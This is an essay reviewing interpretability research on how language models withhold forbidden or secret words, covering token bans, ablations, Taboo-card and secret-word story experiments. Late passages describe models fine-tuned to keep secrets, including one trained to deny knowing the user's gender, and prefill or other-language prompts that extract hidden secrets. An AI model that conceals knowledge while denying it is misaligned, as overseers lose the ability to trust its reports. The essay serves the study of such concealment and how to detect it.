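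Software can also block the word directly. Candussio and colleagues set the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity at every step, so the model cannot produce the words, however likely they would otherwise be. Gemma then followed the rules on 98.5% of cards, and in almost all the remaining cases it gave away the target word itself. A gentler version lets the model write freely and backtracks whenever it completes a forbidden word. This version also produced descriptions that were easier to guess from. When another copy of Gemma read them, the target was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of cards, compared with 11.3% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the model overcautious, so it leaves out useful information as well as the forbidden words.

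## What the representation does while the word is withheld

It can seem obvious that a model must have polar bears active inside it in order to avoid mentioning them. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model may have to keep checking possible continuations against the forbidden concept. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, make a similar point about attention. They argue that a transformer must attend to a word in order to avoid it, which gives the word a way to influence the text. Written out in steps, the argument is:

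1. To keep a word out of its text, a model must notice when it would otherwise say the word.
2. To notice this, it must represent the word.
3. So the word's representation must be active the whole time the model is avoiding it.

### Avoiding a word without noticing it

A model needs to suppress a forbidden word only when it might otherwise say it. Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short joke. For 11 of the 15 secret words, including "violin" and "justice", Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. "Violin" may have been active somewhere in the model, but the model didn't need to suppress it to tell that joke.

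Software can also block a word that the model would otherwise be likely to produce, without processing the word's meaning. In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues banned every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word's stem before the model wrote anything. This removed an average of 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens per card. On one card, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contained the common words "per" and "la", so the software banned 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" (width). Their backtracking version detects forbidden words only by comparing the letters of each finished word with a list.

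These methods work outside the network. They show that a word can be avoided without a concept of it, but a model that obeys an instruction has to connect the prohibition to its choice of next word internally.

### Needing the word only for a moment

A suppressor head can make that connection. The best-studied copy-suppression head in GPT-2, for example, acts only when the model is predicting a word that is already in the context. While the model is writing about wind, it isn't predicting "bears", so the head doesn't act. This mechanism does require some representation of the word, but only where the model would otherwise say it.

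The prohibition doesn't have to stay active throughout the answer, because attention heads can still read "Do not mention polar bears" many sentences later. Two small experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest that models hold concepts this way. In one, a user asked the model to think of an item from some category but not reveal it yet. Across seven such prompts, the item the model eventually named already ranked at or near the top of the Jacobian lens while the model was reading the request, so later tokens could retrieve the choice from the prompt.

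In the other, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting. Citrus words appeared in the lens at "ook" and the answer to the calculation at "on". At tokens where one was in the lens's top ten, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Both still usually appeared in the lens at some point during the copying. A concept can drop out of the lens at one token and come back at another, although here the model was told to think about the concept rather than avoid it.

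*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, the replication on 14 open models, also fits this account because the concept stayed close to baseline on average under "don't think". But copying rarely gave the models a reason to say the word, so the Arctic description would be a better test. Researchers could block attention to the instruction everywhere except where "polar" or "bear" was a likely next token. If the model still avoided mentioning bears, that would suggest it does not need to keep the prohibition active throughout.

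### Removing "France" at two depths

The most direct evidence that a model uses a concept to avoid saying it comes from an appendix to the same global workspace paper. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that hint at something without naming it. One implies France by describing a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and a climb up a well-known iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did *not* describe.

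Dehaene and colleagues had suggested this design, which comes from psychology. People can give a primed response without being aware of the prime, but psychologists treat deliberately avoiding that response as a sign of conscious processing.

Gurnee and colleagues kept the 63 items that the model handled well. It had to give the implied answer with a probability of at least 85% when asked for it, and at most 15% when asked for something else. They then ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector in either the early or the late part of the workspace:

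| Layers ablated | Asked for the implied country | Asked for a different country |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | Says "France" about as often as before | Says "France" about five times as often |
| 75–92 | Says "France" less often | Says "France" even less often than before |

(The layer numbers are positions on a scale of 0 to 100. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) converts the edges of the workspace, 38 and 92, to layers 24 and 57 of Gemma 3 27B.)

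The early representation of France helps the model avoid saying "France", while the late one helps it say the word. This fits the result in Qwen2.5-7B, where failures and successes separated only in the last few layers. General damage to the model can't explain the effect, because an equally large change along the direction of another concept from the same category affected avoidance only slightly, and significantly less than the change along the France direction did.

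Even after a fivefold increase, the model may still avoid the word most of the time. If it originally said "France" 2% of the time, for example, it would now say it 10% of the time. So the early representation contributes to avoidance, but the model may not need it.

Gurnee and colleagues also conclude that the model doesn't need the early representation to name the concept, but this is less certain because they chose items on which naming was already very reliable. A fall from 99.9% to 99.5% would hardly show on a graph, even though it divides the odds of naming the concept correctly by five. The model may also be able to rebuild what the researchers removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction in the second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing the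 ten directions that best reconstructed the activation left only 6. In Claude, later layers might recover "France" from the croissants and the Louvre.

The larger problem for the general argument is that the prompt never names France. The model must work out which country the sentence describes before it can avoid naming it, and the early ablation may destroy that conclusion. An instruction like "Do not mention polar bears" contains the word, so the model's attention heads can read it again if an ablation erases it from the middle layers. Repeating the experiment with "The country you must not name is France" added to the prompt would show how much of the effect depends on the model having to infer the answer.

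The task also requires a single answer, so the researchers test the model just as it is deciding whether to say "France". The result is good evidence that the representation has an effect at that moment, but it doesn't show whether the concept stays active through a page of text about something else.

### Three ways to play Taboo

Candussio and colleagues compared forbidding words in the prompt, blocking them in software and suppressing them inside the model. They used 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. A second copy of Gemma did the guessing:

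| Method, with Gemma 3 4B | Followed the rules | Used a forbidden word exactly | Target in top ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% |
| Forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Internal features suppressed | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% |

Of the four restricted methods, suppressing the features gave the most guessable descriptions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the model loses the forbidden words but keeps the associations around them. However, nearly a third of these descriptions still contain a forbidden word, and forbidden words are on the card because they are good clues. The unrestricted descriptions, which break the rules most often, are also the easiest to guess. Comparing only the descriptions that follow the rules would be fairer. Suppression's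 advantage over blocking also disappears when gpt-oss-20b does the guessing.

Eight people also guessed the target from some of the descriptions. They were right in 24 of 63 guesses (38%) when software had blocked the words, 9 of 29 (31%) when the researchers had suppressed features, and 15 of 64 (23%) when the prompt had listed the words. There were too few guesses to rank the methods. In a separate test, people identified the target from other people's descriptions 85 to 95% of the time, so the models' descriptions were poor under every method.

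Suppressing features also caused many descriptions to switch out of Italian. This could make compliance look better than it was, because an English description will rarely contain a forbidden Italian word, even if it uses the same concept. In the sample that people read, about 45% of these descriptions switched, mostly into English, French or Spanish, compared with about 6% when software blocked the words.

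In the study, suppressing the concepts made the model say the words less often. But the prompt in that condition didn't forbid anything, so there was no instruction for the representations to help the model follow, and the result isn't evidence against the argument that avoidance requires activation. The researchers intervened at layer 29 of 34, about 85% of the way through the model. This is within the late range where Gurnee and colleagues also found that removing a concept made the model less likely to say it.

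An informative experiment would combine the two methods by listing the forbidden words in the prompt and suppressing their features at an earlier layer. If the model needs those representations to obey, it should then use the forbidden words more often. This would be fairly easy to try because ready-made features exist for layer 17 of this model, which is halfway through and within the early range.

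### Stories with a secret word

Even if a model never writes a forbidden word, the word can influence the rest of its text. Holtzman and West gave seven models from 2025 and early 2026 a secret word, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. One version of the prompt included the instruction "Do not mention this word, reference it, or hint at it in any way." A stronger version added "Actively avoid any themes, imagery, or word choices that could be associated with it."

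A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to choose the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. The second copy saw every pair in both orders, because some models were strongly biased toward the first story. In a harder test, it read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word.

| Model | Right choice, told not to reveal | Right choice, told to avoid all associations | Named the secret, told not to reveal |
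|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

None of the stories contained its secret word. But when the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. That story broke the instruction, which also ruled out hints.

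Under the stronger instruction, most models wrote stories so far from the secret word that the guesser usually picked the other story. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and then drives at over ninety. The guesser chose wrongly 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4, but only a reader who knew that the writer was avoiding something would think to reverse those choices. The guesser named the secret itself in 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45 of 210 under the milder instruction.

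These percentages are less precise than they look. Each model wrote only 15 stories per condition, and the 420 comparisons behind most of the figures reuse those stories in different pairs. The significance tests assume the comparisons are independent, so they overstate the certainty. This matters most for the scores just below 50%, which Holtzman and West interpret as a reversed signal. GPT-5.4 always matched "entropy" to the right story and never matched "bracket", so a few unusual stories could have produced its average. The large effects are more convincing, especially since Opus also matched the stories of DeepSeek, Llama and Sonnet to their secrets 66 to 87% of the time.

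The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters left no detectable trace of the secret, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84%. Holtzman and West conclude that larger models leak more. But each model was guessing from its own stories, so the small ones may have been bad at guessing. If the result for the 8-billion-parameter model holds, a concept could be decodable in a model without noticeably affecting its stories, since the probe experiments detected forbidden concepts in Llama-3.1-8B.

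### Does the prohibition cause the leak?

Most of the leak seems to come from mentioning the word. In a control condition, the prompt only said "Your word is 'violin'", without forbidding anything, and the guesser was right 97 to 100% of the time for four of the five models studied most closely. Telling the models not to reveal the word lowered the guesser's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by 57 for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time in both conditions. If checking for the forbidden word caused the leak, adding the prohibition should have increased it. But "Your word is" sounds like an invitation to use the word, so a more neutral mention might cause a smaller leak.

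The task also gives the secret unusual influence. "Write a short story" leaves the subject open, and the secret is the only specific idea in the prompt, so it can easily tip the choice between two settings that would otherwise be equally likely. The trace mostly disappeared in tasks that left less open. Scores for short jokes were between 46% and 55%, and for five-paragraph essays only Llama was clearly above chance.

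Holtzman and West also tried telling models to focus on a decoy word. With Llama, this brought detection of the real secret down to 51%, while the guesser detected the decoy 71% of the time. In 75 such trials, the guesser named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that the model writes towards one concept or the other. But with so few correct guesses, there would be about a one in five chance of no overlap even if naming the secret and naming the decoy were unrelated.

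Ramnauth and Scassellati found a much smaller effect in ordinary descriptions. They scored how close each answer was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Answers written under the prohibition scored 0.012 higher than answers to the same prompt without it (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021, d = 0.23). If the differences follow a bell curve, the answer written under the prohibition would be closer to the concept in about 59% of pairs. Describing the forbidden concept instead of naming it produced the same average shift, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating the name.

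The true shift may be somewhat larger, because some of the answers used for comparison named the concept, which would have raised their scores.

The shift may occur because the model keeps the concept active to detect it, and some of that activity affects the text, or because the instruction makes the topic relevant. For example, when the prompt ruled out self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. A person given the same prompt might do so too, because they could reasonably infer that the reader was concerned about self-harm but didn't want it named.

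Both explanations involve the concept's representation, because the prompt can influence the text only through the model's activations, but they differ on what the representation is for. I think the second is more likely for most of these results, since the story experiment found a stronger trace when nothing was forbidden. Ablating the concept while the model writes its answer would be a better test, because the word should return only if the representation was helping to suppress it.

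Under the stronger instruction in the story experiment, the model must instead use information about the secret to choose a distant subject. With this instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those where the secret was "bracket" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The prohibition seems to have overridden Sonnet's usual setting, but chance could also explain this, since three or four of the other stories had no lighthouse either.

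### Secrets that the prompt never mentions

The Taboo models that Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned avoid the mention confound, because the secret word appears in neither the prompt nor the training conversations. In the model whose secret was "smile", the logit lens showed a clear peak for the word at around layers 30 to 37 of 42. The peaks tended to fall on commas and on words like "a" and "the", much like the traces of forbidden concepts in the copying experiments. But a model needs to represent "smile" to give good hints about it, so the peak may be unrelated to withholding the word.

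A model asked directly for its secret word can refuse without giving a hint. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained new copies with the secrets "gold", "moon" and "flag". They mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, because the narrower training had biased the earlier models' activations towards their secrets and made the secrets unrealistically easy to detect. When the researchers asked the new models to reveal their word, internal readings were of little help in identifying it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that these models can refuse without accessing the secret, so its representation is present in only a fraction of the responses.

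This is the clearest case against the claim that withholding a word requires activating it, but it isn't conclusive, because the logit lens and learned features can miss a representation. The same study includes a model trained to know the user's gender but deny knowing it. In some examples, signals for "female" were strong during the denial, though the researchers chose those examples for clarity.

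Training can also suppress a word without suppressing the concept. Cywiński and colleagues found that starting a model's reply with words like "My secret is:" exposed over 90% of the secrets in two of their three kinds of model, but worked less well on the third, the Taboo models. Training had strongly suppressed the specific English word in the Taboo models, and asking for the secret in another language made it noticeably easier to extract.

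A model that gets the instruction only in its prompt can't rely on this kind of training. If it is told "Do not mention polar bears" and asked to describe the Arctic, it has to identify the forbidden word from the prompt, and it can't complete the task by refusing to answer. It may therefore have to use the concept at some points where a trained Taboo model would not.
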